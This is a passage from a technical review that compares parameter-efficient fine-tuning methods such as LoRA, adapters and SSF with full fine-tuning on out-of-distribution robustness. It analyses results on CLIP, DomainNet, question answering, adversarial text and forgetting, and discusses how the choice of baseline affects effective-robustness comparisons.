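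LP-FT is a form of full fine-tuning, so this gain can't come from training fewer parameters. It means the full fine-tuning curve depends heavily on how the head is initialized. A PEFT method that beats full fine-tuning with a randomly initialized head might only have beaten a poor version of full fine-tuning.

It is less clear whether LP-FT is more robust than the linear probe. LP-FT was 2.8 points better on ID data and 2.7 points better on OOD data, so its ρ is higher only if the baseline's average slope is below about 1.

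Measurements of the features partly fit the theory. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. As the theory predicts, LP-FT moved them much less, by 0.0011 and 0.0009. But full fine-tuning moved the source features only about 13% farther than the shifted ones, whereas in the linear model some features don't change at all. Distortion in real networks may involve more than this difference.

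### PEFT on CLIP

Mai and colleagues tested PEFT more directly by training CLIP on 100 ImageNet photographs per class and testing it on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The OOD column is the average over these four test sets. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Higher ρ than full fine-tuning if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.0% | 42.5% | – |
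| Adapter | 75.0% | 56.9% | Always |
| LayerNorm (trains the normalization layers) | 74.8% | 55.9% | β is increasing |
| FacT (a low-rank update shared across layers) | 74.7% | 56.1% | β is increasing |
| BitFit | 75.3% | 55.4% | Average slope is below 48 |
| AdaptFormer (adapters alongside existing layers) | 75.6% | 56.1% | Average slope is below 23 |
| Convpass (adapters with convolutions) | 76.3% | 54.7% | Average slope is below 9.4 |
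| RepAdapter (linear adapters) | 76.5% | 56.2% | Average slope is below 9.1 |
| LoRA | 76.6% | 55.9% | Average slope is below 8.4 |

The adapter matches full fine-tuning's ID accuracy exactly and is 14.4 points better on the shifted data, so its ρ is also 14.4 points higher. LoRA would have no advantage only if ordinary models gained more than eight points of average OOD accuracy for each point of ID accuracy. ImageNet-A has a baseline about that steep for strong models, but it is only one of the four test sets. If the other three have slopes of about 1, the average slope is closer to 3.

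Underfitting can't explain this result in the usual way, because the PEFT models fit the source data about as well as the fully fine-tuned model. The OOD differences are also far too large to be sampling noise.

A randomly initialized head can't explain the difference in robustness either, because Mai and colleagues built the starting head from CLIP's representations of the class names, which made it a reasonable classifier before training. They suggest that PEFT preserves CLIP's robust features because it updates so few parameters.

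The learning rate is another possible explanation. The paper gives a single rate of 0.00003 for these runs, although its other experiments, on a differently pretrained model, used rates between 0.0005 and 0.01. As the language-model results showed, LoRA's best rate can be more than 30 times that of full fine-tuning. A rate this low may therefore have kept the PEFT models unusually close to CLIP while moving the fully fine-tuned model much further. The eight PEFT methods change different parts of the network, yet their OOD accuracies are within 2.2 points of each other. A shared cause, such as a small overall change from CLIP, seems more likely than a benefit specific to adapters or low-rank matrices.

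The table also contains only one point on the full fine-tuning curve. A run with fewer steps or a lower learning rate might have reached 75% ID accuracy with much better OOD accuracy. LP-FT on the same kind of CLIP model had 81.7% ID accuracy and about 60.6% on the same four shifts, using a different recipe and the entire ImageNet training set, which is about 13 times larger. Both accuracies are higher than any PEFT result in the table, although the extra data make the comparison unequal.

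### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

There is a simple way to make a fully fine-tuned model more robust after training has finished. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed it in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2021) under the name WiSE-FT. It takes a weighted average of the zero-shot model's weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned model's weights θ₁:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

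The coefficient α ranges from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). At α = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its zero-shot and fine-tuned values. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run.

Mai and colleagues extended the method to PEFT. For BitFit, they average the bias terms. For LoRA, averaging the full weight matrices gives

(1 − α)W₀ + α(W₀ + BA) = W₀ + αBA,

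so it amounts to scaling LoRA's correction by α. For adapters, they scale the adapter's output instead, which mixes features rather than weights. In each case they also average the two heads.

Interpolation improved the PEFT models on both ID and OOD data. Full fine-tuning was far behind them on OOD data before interpolation, but afterwards it was better on both ID and OOD data, even when the PEFT models were interpolated too. Mai and colleagues plot these results as curves over α and do not list the accuracies.

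The interpolated model can match a PEFT model's ID accuracy and still have higher OOD accuracy, so its ρ is also higher at that point, whatever the baseline. The claim that "PEFT is more robust" therefore holds in this experiment only when both models are used without further changes after training. Interpolation, which takes little extra compute, gave the fully fine-tuned model a better combination of ID and OOD accuracy than PEFT reached.

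The interpolation result suggests that full fine-tuning changed the weights in a useful direction, and that the size of the changes was part of the problem. PEFT may get some of its advantage by making smaller changes. The result doesn't mean that the fully fine-tuned model had kept CLIP's robustness, because interpolation mixes the pretrained weights back in.

WiSE-FT still needs a complete set of weights for each task, so LoRA keeps its storage advantage. WiSE-FT also requires choosing α, and choosing it by accuracy on the shifted test set would use information that an ordinary PEFT run doesn't have. Finally, WiSE-FT needs a zero-shot model to average with, which CLIP provides but a network with a completely new head does not.

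### A different result on DomainNet

In their DomainNet experiment, Li and colleagues found almost the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues had found. Averaged over training domains, full fine-tuning had the highest OOD robustness (73% ± 2) and linear probing the lowest (61% ± 5). The PEFT methods were similar to one another and to full fine-tuning.

The paper describes OOD robustness as a model's ability to generalize across domains, but gives no formula for it. It measures this ability by testing on domains absent from fine-tuning. This seems to be a form of raw OOD accuracy, and it isn't adjusted for ID accuracy. The reported values are each run's peak during training rather than its final value.

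That makes the 12-point gap hard to interpret. Linear probing often underfits, so the probe could be less accurate on shifted data and still be on the line, as it was on CIFAR-10.1.

Still, Kumar and colleagues also used DomainNet, and their probe was 24 points ahead on raw OOD accuracy. Several differences could account for this:

- **Pretraining.** Li and colleagues used a model pretrained to classify ImageNet-21k, which consists mainly of ordinary photographs. Its frozen features may be poor for sketches, infographics and quick drawings. Feature distortion predicts an advantage for linear probing only when the pretrained features are good for both the source and the shifted data.
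- **Amount of data.** Their version of DomainNet has about 587,000 images across the six domains. Kumar and colleagues trained on about 20,000, which might have been too few for full fine-tuning to work well.
- **Choice of checkpoint.** Reporting the peak removes any later loss of OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues chose checkpoints by ID validation accuracy in their main results. This probably explains only a little, because their probe stayed ahead even when they chose checkpoints by OOD accuracy.
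- **Tuning.** Li and colleagues chose separate learning rates for each method and domain. For LoRA these were 2.5 to 5 times the rate for full fine-tuning. If the common rate in the CLIP experiment favored PEFT, separate rates would tend to reduce its lead.

In the same study, models fine-tuned on real photographs had lower OOD robustness (64% ± 5) than models fine-tuned on infographics (73% ± 4) or quick drawings (72% ± 3). But the test domains also differed, since models trained on photographs were tested on quick drawings and vice versa. Differences in OOD robustness between training domains therefore reflect both the effect of fine-tuning and the difficulty of the tests.

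### Which comparisons need a fitted line

Some older results help explain the disagreement and show how far the sign rule applies. Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2022) introduced SSF in *Scaling & Shifting Your Features*. The method multiplies each feature by a trained number and adds another. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned it on the full ImageNet training set. They report an error score for ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, so lower is better.

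| Method | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 83.6% | 34.5% | 51.3% | 46.5 |
| Linear probing | 82.0% | 33.9% | 52.9% | 46.9 |
| Adapter | 82.7% | 42.2% | 54.1% | 42.7 |
| Bias terms only | 82.7% | 42.1% | 55.9% | 41.9 |
| Visual prompt tuning, first layer | 82.1% | 30.9% | 53.7% | 46.9 |
| Visual prompt tuning, every layer | 82.5% | 39.1% | 53.5% | 43.1 |
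| SSF | 83.1% | 45.9% | 56.8% | 41.5 |

Visual prompt tuning trains extra vectors that sit beside the image's own representation, much as prefix tuning does for text.

Every other method in the table has lower ID accuracy than full fine-tuning but does better on ImageNet-R, so it has a higher ρ than full fine-tuning on that shift under any increasing baseline. The same is true of the adapter, bias tuning, SSF and the deeper form of prompt tuning on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. These conclusions don't depend on a fitted line, but they cover only one recipe for full fine-tuning. The table has no LP-FT run and no full fine-tuning curve.

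Linear probing and first-layer prompt tuning were less accurate than full fine-tuning on both ImageNet and ImageNet-A, so whether they have a higher ρ than full fine-tuning on ImageNet-A depends on the baseline. Linear probing has a higher ρ if the baseline's average slope is above 0.4, and first-layer prompt tuning does if it is above 2.4. The ImageNet-A baseline is steep for strong models, which suggests that both methods have a higher ρ. But their τ is negative, and full fine-tuning is the better choice for accuracy on ImageNet-A.

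Comparisons between PEFT methods are often less reliable than comparisons with full fine-tuning. SSF beat the adapter by 3.7 points on ImageNet-A, but also by 0.4 points on ImageNet. With a baseline slope of 8, the ImageNet difference would predict about 3 points of that lead. Lian and colleagues conclude that SSF is more robust than the other PEFT methods, but its lead over the adapter on ImageNet-A may mostly reflect a better fit to ImageNet. That explanation is much less plausible on ImageNet-R, where the baseline would need a slope of about 7 to account for SSF's lead.

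The sign rule can sometimes rank PEFT methods too. In the CLIP results from Mai and colleagues, LoRA had 1.6 points higher ID accuracy than the adapter but 1.0 point lower OOD accuracy, so the adapter had the higher ρ on the average of the four shifts. The difference is small enough that it might not hold with other random seeds.

Measuring the size of an advantage also requires a baseline. On ImageNet-A, the CLIP probe of Kumar and colleagues was 17.9 points more accurate than full fine-tuning, although its ID accuracy was 2.0 points lower. Its ρ was therefore more than 17.9 points higher under any increasing baseline, and with a slope of eight the difference would be about 34 points. The exact size depends heavily on the baseline, which is hard to estimate for this test set.

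The SSF results also suggest that pretraining explains much of the conflict over linear probing. Both Kumar and colleagues and Lian and colleagues fine-tuned the same size of vision transformer on ImageNet. These are the differences between linear probing and full fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Pretraining | ID accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −2.0 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
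| ImageNet-21k | −1.5 | −0.6 | +1.6 |

The ID differences are similar, so a baseline would correct both rows by roughly the same amount. The probe has a large lead only with CLIP, which was pretrained on much broader data. The training recipes also differed, so this is not a controlled test of pretraining. But Li and colleagues also started from ImageNet-21k, and their weak result for linear probing is consistent with this pattern.

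The table is also evidence that changing a model less does not by itself make it more robust. Linear probing leaves every feature unchanged, yet the adapter, bias tuning and SSF all beat it on every shift. Their ID accuracy was at most 1.1 points higher, which under an ordinary baseline is too little to explain SSF's 3.9-point lead on ImageNet-R. Adapting the features to some extent seems to help on shifted data as well as on source data.

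### Newer methods that control the size of the change

Several recent methods try to keep a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained weights while still letting it learn the task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LARGO*, do this for LoRA. Their method rescales LoRA's correction in each layer during training:

W = W₀ + c · AB, with c = γ_a γ_b / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

A and B are LoRA's two thin matrices (in the reverse of the usual order), and γ_a and γ_b are limits that the method learns separately for each layer. The method initializes A and B from a scaled-down decomposition of the pretrained weights instead of random values.

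The factor c works much like α in WiSE-FT, except that it varies by layer and is learned during training. A natural control would be an ordinary LoRA model whose correction is scaled down after training. If this control did equally well, the benefit would come from making a smaller change and not from learning the limits.

Zhang and colleagues report that LARGO has superior OOD performance on DomainNet and ImageNet, with competitive ID accuracy. The sign rule is enough to show that LARGO is more robust where its OOD accuracy is higher and its ID accuracy is not, but if both are higher, the comparison also requires a baseline.

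Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, start from an older method called Mixout. During training, Mixout keeps swapping a random selection of the fine-tuned weights for their pretrained values, which pulls the model back toward where it started. The new version, GMixout, keeps each random selection for k steps before drawing another. It also replaces the fixed pretrained values Φ₀ with an anchor that moves as the model learns:

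Φᵢ = λΦᵢ₋₁ + (1 − λ)Δᵢ.

Here Δᵢ contains the weights at the end of the i-th block of k steps, and λ sets how slowly the anchor moves. The method resembles averaging many related models. For the average of M separately trained models, the expected OOD error is approximately

bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance,

plus a term that grows as the models' weights move apart. Averaging therefore helps most when the models make different errors but their weights stay close together. Changing the selection less often is a way to make the averaged models differ more.

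Aminbeidokhti and colleagues first compared existing methods for fine-tuning CLIP on DomainNet sketches. None of the methods beat the zero-shot model on photographs, paintings and clip art. One method, which takes a moving average of the weights during full fine-tuning, improved ID accuracy but was much less accurate than the PEFT methods on the shifted domains. By the sign rule, its ρ is lower than the zero-shot model's under any increasing baseline. Its τ relative to the zero-shot model is also negative, which means that fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the shifted images.

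Unlike the moving average, WiSE-FT lifted full fine-tuning above PEFT, although both methods average weights. The moving average combines weights from different points in training, whereas WiSE-FT combines the fine-tuned weights with the original CLIP weights in a chosen proportion. The two results come from different source data, but they suggest that the proportion of pretrained weights in the average matters more than averaging itself.

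Staying close to the pretrained weights works less well when those weights suit the task badly. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, where zero-shot performance is poor, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that LoRA variants designed for robustness were less effective than on DomainNet. They suggest that low-rank updates may not allow enough adaptation there. They report that GMixout, which uses a moving anchor, outperforms Mixout and strong PEFT methods across five image benchmarks. As with LARGO, higher accuracy both ID and OOD would show that the model is better, but not necessarily that its ρ is higher.

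## Language models: parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning compared

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, the most direct test of PEFT by effective robustness, found that PEFT methods fall on about the same line as full fine-tuning in question answering. In the CLIP experiments, by contrast, PEFT did far better on shifted images than an ordinary full fine-tuning run.

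### PEFT on the question-answering line

The researchers tested more than 350 language models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the source dataset, and the 15 shifted datasets included its four newer counterparts as well as trivia, medical articles, film plots and school science questions. For each model, the researchers compared the F1 score on SQuAD with the average F1 score on the shifted datasets, using a logit scale.

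The models answered in one of two formats. In span prediction, a new final layer marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Prompt fine-tuning adds no layer and trains the model to write the answer as text. The researchers trained two kinds of adapter, prefix tuning, and LoRA on several architectures and model sizes. In both formats, these methods were not noticeably more or less robust than full fine-tuning.

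The baseline is fitted to fully fine-tuned models, so underfitting alone should not give PEFT a higher ρ. The baseline combines many pretrained models, so it isn't the full fine-tuning curve of any one of them. This is less of a problem because neither architecture nor size had much effect on ρ among fine-tuned models.

The researchers judged the PEFT models from a plot and did not report an average ρ for them or test for equivalence, so the result is weaker evidence of equality than it may sound. Such a test would set a margin in advance, say one point, and check whether the confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Without that test, the plot can rule out a lead like the 14 points in the CLIP experiment but probably not a lead of one or two points.

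Most models also had only one run. The researchers fully fine-tuned one model, RoBERTa Large, six times with different data orders and starting layers, and its average ρ hardly changed. They report no such check for PEFT.

Training settings also differed. For span prediction, PEFT ran for 15 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. Full fine-tuning ran for two epochs at 0.00003. Since ρ declines during fine-tuning in image models, the longer schedule might have reduced PEFT's robustness, although nobody has shown that it did here.

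Finally, the study uses only one source dataset, of Wikipedia passages, and its newest models date from 2022. Averaging over 15 datasets could also hide differences between them. On DROP, for instance, scores rise quickly once a model passes about 70 F1 on SQuAD, so a single straight line fits badly.

### Answer format and the number of examples

Some models in the study were clearly above the line, including zero-shot models and models using in-context learning, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt without changing any weights. On SQuAD, the best model beat the best in-context model by more than ten points, but the two had similar scores on the shifted datasets.

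Few-shot models also differed by format, with those using prompt fine-tuning above the line and those using span prediction close to it. For GPT models with more than a billion parameters, ρ fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

This suggests that robustness depended more on the amount and format of the SQuAD training data than on how many weights fine-tuning changed. The researchers think prompt fine-tuning keeps some of the zero-shot model's robustness because it reuses the existing output layer. This might partly explain the contrast with CLIP, which could classify images reasonably well before fine-tuning. A language model with a new span-prediction layer has no comparable skill to preserve. But this can't be the whole explanation, because PEFT had no noticeable advantage with prompts either.

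*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examined whether such patterns hold more widely, using 14 datasets and three tasks: question answering, judging whether a review is positive, and natural language inference (NLI), which involves determining how one sentence relates logically to another.

Their approach is well suited to comparing fine-tuning methods. They trained each model on subsets of the source data of different sizes, tuned the settings separately for each size, and interpolated between the results to get a curve of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. This let them compare models at equal ID accuracy without a separate baseline.

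They varied the adaptation method, the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. These were the effects on average OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy:

| Change | NLI | Reviews | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based instead of standard fine-tuning | Higher with few examples | Higher with few examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | Little change | Higher | Little change |
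| More pretraining data | Higher | Higher | Little change |

The advantage of prompts disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for NLI and 130 for reviews. Zero-shot models were on or below the curve for prompt-based fine-tuning, so avoiding the source data brought no extra robustness on these tasks.

The averages also hid exceptions. Larger models were less robust when trained on SST-2, which consists of single sentences from reviews, and tested on IMDb, which has whole paragraphs. They improved on the short texts but not on the long ones.

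"Adaptation method" here means standard fine-tuning, prompt-based fine-tuning or zero-shot use. Liu, Kumar and colleagues did not test PEFT and suggest it as future work. But their results are a reason not to assume that the null result for PEFT on question answering holds for other tasks, since model size and pretraining data had effects on some tasks but not on question answering.

### Robustness on one test set may not carry over to another

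Robustness can vary even between test sets for the same task. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) studied this in three families of language models, OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on at most 128 examples from one of two NLI datasets, MNLI or SNLI. They then tested checkpoints from throughout training on seven other NLI test sets.

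For each test set d, they fitted a function f_d that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The residual at checkpoint t is

e_d(t) = OOD_d(t) − f_d(ID(t)).

Boglioni and colleagues point out that this has the same form as ρ. But they fitted f_d to the LoRA model's own checkpoints, so the residuals average about zero however robust the method is. The residuals show when a model did better or worse than its own trend. The experiment has no full fine-tuning runs, so it can't show which method is more robust.

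If robustness were a general property of a checkpoint, one with a high residual on one test set would tend to have high residuals on the others. Often this was not the case. The table gives the correlation between residuals on RTE, a general NLI test, and PAWS, which contains misleading paraphrases, for models trained on MNLI:

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | +0.63 |
| OPT 30B | +0.48 |
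| SmolLM 3B | +0.56 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.99 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.93 |
| OLMo2 32B | +0.29 |

In the 7B version of OLMo2, the checkpoints that did unexpectedly well on RTE did unexpectedly badly on PAWS. In the 32B version, the correlation between unexpected performance on the two datasets was weakly positive.

Some of these reversals could be noise. OPT 30B, trained on SNLI, scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. Small fluctuations around chance are little evidence about robustness. Neighboring checkpoints are also similar, which makes large correlations more likely to occur by accident.

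The baselines were also much less reliable than those for image models. Straight-line fits had an average R² of 0.45, and flexible curves had 0.62. Residuals from the straight lines varied with in-distribution accuracy, so Boglioni and colleagues used the curves for their main results.

If LoRA led on only one OOD test set, that would be weak evidence that it is more robust in general. The comparison requires several test sets, with a separate result for each.

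### Adversarial text

In *Look Within or Beyond?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that full fine-tuning is more robust than PEFT and recommend it where resources allow. Their evidence comes from adversarial text, a synthetic shift. AdvGLUE alters examples from several standard language tasks, and Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading text to the passages.

They report scores on both the original and the adversarial data but do not adjust the adversarial scores for the original ones. The differences below are PEFT minus full fine-tuning, in percentage points, calculated from their averages. The AdvGLUE figures are accuracies and the Adversarial SQuAD figures are F1 scores. IA3 is a PEFT method that trains vectors to rescale a model's internal activations.

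| Model and method | Adversarial test | Original difference | Adversarial difference | PEFT has the higher ρ if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA | AdvGLUE | +1.3 | −5.7 | Never, if β is increasing |
| RoBERTa-large, LoRA | AdvGLUE | +1.1 | −1.5 | Never, if β is increasing |
| RoBERTa-base, prefix tuning | AdvGLUE | −1.9 | −1.9 | Average slope is above 1.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, LoRA | Adversarial SQuAD | −3.0 | −2.0 | Average slope is above 0.7 |
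| RoBERTa-large, LoRA | Adversarial SQuAD | −1.6 | −1.6 | Average slope is above 1.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, BitFit | Adversarial SQuAD | −2.3 | −4.2 | Average slope is above 1.8 |
| OPT-13B, LoRA | Adversarial SQuAD | +1.0 | −0.4 | Never, if β is increasing |
| OPT-13B, IA3 | Adversarial SQuAD | −5.0 | −2.0 | Average slope is above 0.4 |

On AdvGLUE, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on the original data and worse on the adversarial data, so full fine-tuning had the higher ρ by the sign rule. This is fairly good evidence against LoRA on that benchmark, at least for these training runs.

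With RoBERTa-base, LoRA's entire lead on the original data comes from one task, RTE. Without RTE, LoRA and full fine-tuning both average 90.7% accuracy on the original data, and full fine-tuning's lead on the adversarial data falls from 5.7 points to 2.9. The smaller lead may be more reliable, because almost all the adversarial RTE scores are multiples of 1/81, which suggests a test set of only 81 examples.

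The Adversarial SQuAD results are less clear. With RoBERTa-base, full fine-tuning beat LoRA on both the original and the adversarial questions. A rough baseline through the fully fine-tuned base and large models has a slope of about 1.5, which would put LoRA's ρ 2.6 points above full fine-tuning's. Two models are too few for a reliable baseline, but full fine-tuning's higher adversarial score doesn't establish that it has greater effective robustness.

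Liu, Xu and colleagues also offer theoretical arguments. They prove that PEFT can reach only a strict subset of the models that full fine-tuning can reach, so the most robust model full fine-tuning could find is at least as robust as the best PEFT could find. But training doesn't optimize for robustness, so full fine-tuning may not find that model. Linear probing also reaches only a subset of the models available to full fine-tuning, yet it did better on several large image shifts.

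Another argument concerns small disturbances ε to the trained model. They approximate the resulting change in a PEFT model's loss as

ΔL ≈ ½ ε∥ᵀ H⁺ ε∥ + ε⊥ᵀ∇L.

Here ε∥ is the part of the disturbance in directions that PEFT can train, and ε⊥ is the rest. H⁺ comes from the curvature of the loss in the trainable directions, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Full fine-tuning has no linear term because it can reduce the loss in every direction until the gradient is zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that disturbances raise the loss more under PEFT.

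The formula doesn't support that conclusion for every disturbance. Reversing ε⊥ reverses the sign of the linear term, so if a small disturbance raises the loss through this term, the opposite one lowers it. The argument is also about changes to the weights, so linking it to robustness on altered text, let alone text from a new source, would take further assumptions.

### Testing on other subjects

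In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) varied LoRA's rank, which sets the width of its thin matrices and so the number of trained parameters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions (MedMCQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).

On the test data for each training task, LoRA at ranks from 8 to 128 often did better than full fine-tuning. Llama, for example, scored 57% on MMLU with LoRA at every rank and 53% with full fine-tuning. On GSM8K it scored 65% to 71% with LoRA and 56% with full fine-tuning, down from 82% before fine-tuning. Both methods made Llama worse at the task it was trained on, so these runs are a poor basis for a general comparison.

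For data from elsewhere, the published results compare LoRA only with the original model. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Original model | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GSM8K | MathQA | 31.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen | GSM8K | MathQA | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama | MedMCQA | Legal questions | 34.3% | 58.2% |
| Qwen | MedMCQA | Legal questions | 49.5% | 63.9% |
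| Llama | MedMCQA | MathQA | 31.2% | 21.0% |
| Qwen | MedMCQA | GSM8K | 58.3% | 77.5% |

The first two rows are closest to an ordinary distribution shift, because both datasets test mathematics. The others measure transfer to a different subject. None of the rows controls for ID accuracy or includes full fine-tuning, so the study can't show which method is more robust out of distribution.

Some of the gains from fine-tuning may come from learning the expected answer format. A response counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 11.3% on MedMCQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It also did better on GSM8K after training on medical questions than after training on GSM8K itself, where its best LoRA score was 75.0%. The medical questions seem unlikely to have improved its mathematics more than GSM8K did. A fairer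 reference model would already answer in the expected format.

### Learning and forgetting

Testing a model on subjects other than the one it was fine-tuned on also measures forgetting, the loss of skills it had before fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues compared forgetting in LoRA and full fine-tuning while accounting for how much each had learned. This is the same idea as comparing OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy.

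"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" trained Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics for different lengths of time, using LoRA and full fine-tuning, after searching for a good learning rate for each method. It plotted each run's score on the new skill against its average score on three benchmarks of older skills, which covered commonsense reasoning, pronoun resolution and school science. Comparing the two methods' curves at the same new-skill score shows whether one method forgets less for the same amount of learning.

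After training on 20 billion tokens (word pieces) of code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the programming problems and scored 54.5% on the old skills. LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%. From these scores alone, we can't tell whether LoRA retains old skills better or just learned less. Full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens is a better comparison because it solved 21.8% of the problems, close to LoRA's final score. The curves suggest that LoRA forgot less even at equal programming skill.

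The pattern depended on the subject and the kind of training. The two kinds were continued pretraining, on ordinary text or code from the subject, and instruction tuning, on questions with answers.

| Training | Comparison at equal skill |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | LoRA forgets less |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | About the same at first; full fine-tuning later learns much more without forgetting more |
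| Instruction tuning, code | LoRA at rank 256 forgets less |
| Instruction tuning, mathematics | Full fine-tuning has a somewhat better trade-off |

Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less. In instruction tuning on code, ranks 16 and 64 did not reach full fine-tuning's best programming scores, so their forgetting cannot be compared with full fine-tuning's at that level. Rank 256 reached those scores and forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

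Less forgetting doesn't imply higher OOD accuracy on the new task, as the replay-buffer experiment showed for images. A model trained to write Python can likewise retain its commonsense reasoning ability and still fail at programming problems from a new source.

Underfitting also biases raw comparisons of forgetting and OOD accuracy in opposite directions. A model that has learned less from fine-tuning usually forgets less, but it also usually has lower OOD accuracy on the new task. LoRA could therefore score better than full fine-tuning on old skills and worse on OOD accuracy just because it had learned less.

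### Intruder dimensions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* identifies a change in the weights that causes some of LoRA's forgetting. The analysis uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part has a pair of directions, uᵢ and vᵢ, called singular vectors. The singular value σᵢ gives the part's strength. The researchers compared each strong singular vector y in the fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors xᵢ in the pretrained one. They call y an intruder dimension if

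maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where ε is a chosen threshold. In other words, y is a strong direction that resembles none of the original ones.

LoRA models had many intruder dimensions among their ten strongest directions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing directions. In Llama 2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but a LoRA run at rank 2,048 on mathematics had none.

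Among LoRA runs of RoBERTa-base, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting but no significant relationship with accuracy on the new task. High learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, which is consistent with the extra forgetting at those rates.

To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers multiplied the strength of the strongest one in each matrix by a factor λ:

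W_new = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Here W₀ + ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix. Setting λ to 1 leaves this matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder dimension. In one Llama model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that the intruder dimensions were responsible for the forgetting.

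Intruder dimensions can't explain why LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning after a single task, since full fine-tuning has almost none of them. They are more useful for explaining why some LoRA runs forget more than others. In a study that trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, LoRA accumulated intruder dimensions and lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did.

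Weakening intruder dimensions would also be a useful way to study effective robustness. It barely changes ID accuracy, so almost any change in OOD accuracy would be a change in ρ.

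## When the baseline gives the wrong answer

Effective robustness, ρ, is informative only if the baseline correctly predicts ordinary models' accuracy on the shifted data. The prediction can be wrong because the ID test set doesn't cover all the data the models learned from, because ordinary models' accuracies don't fall along a single rising line, or because their ID accuracies are too close together to fit a line. Any of these problems can make PEFT look more or less robust than it is.

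### The wrong source test set

Most work on CLIP's robustness uses ImageNet as the only ID test set, although CLIP did not train on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by comparing 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-type models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, with ImageNetV2 as the shifted data.

Shi and colleagues first plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against accuracy on ImageNet, the ID test set, and the YFCC models had the higher line except at very low accuracies. When they plotted the same ImageNetV2 accuracies against accuracy on an ID test set of held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models mostly had the higher line.

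So neither plot shows that one group is more robust. A model tends to score lower on a test set that doesn't match its training data. This lowers its predicted OOD accuracy, so its actual OOD accuracy looks surprisingly good.

Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both test sets at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

ρ(f) = OOD(f) − β(ID₁(f), ID₂(f)).

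Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, ID₁(f) and ID₂(f). On the logit scale this baseline is a plane instead of a line, with three parameters fit by ordinary linear regression. Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of x and y, so the team also trained on mixtures of the two datasets. They labeled the YFCC test images automatically by matching user tags to ImageNet class names.

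The extra test set made the most difference for LAION-15M, another captioned collection. These are the fits for 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture:

| Shifted data | R², ImageNet only | Mean error, ImageNet only (points) | R², both test sets | Mean error, both test sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 9.23 | 0.982 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 7.90 | 0.937 | 2.10 |
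| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 2.88 | 0.906 | 2.38 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 1.33 | 0.999 | 0.51 |

With ImageNet as the only ID test set, the models trained purely on LAION had an average ρ of 5.96 points across the four shifts. With both test sets, their average was about zero, and the average for models trained purely on ImageNet rose from −5.05 points to about zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers once the baseline accounts for both kinds of training data.

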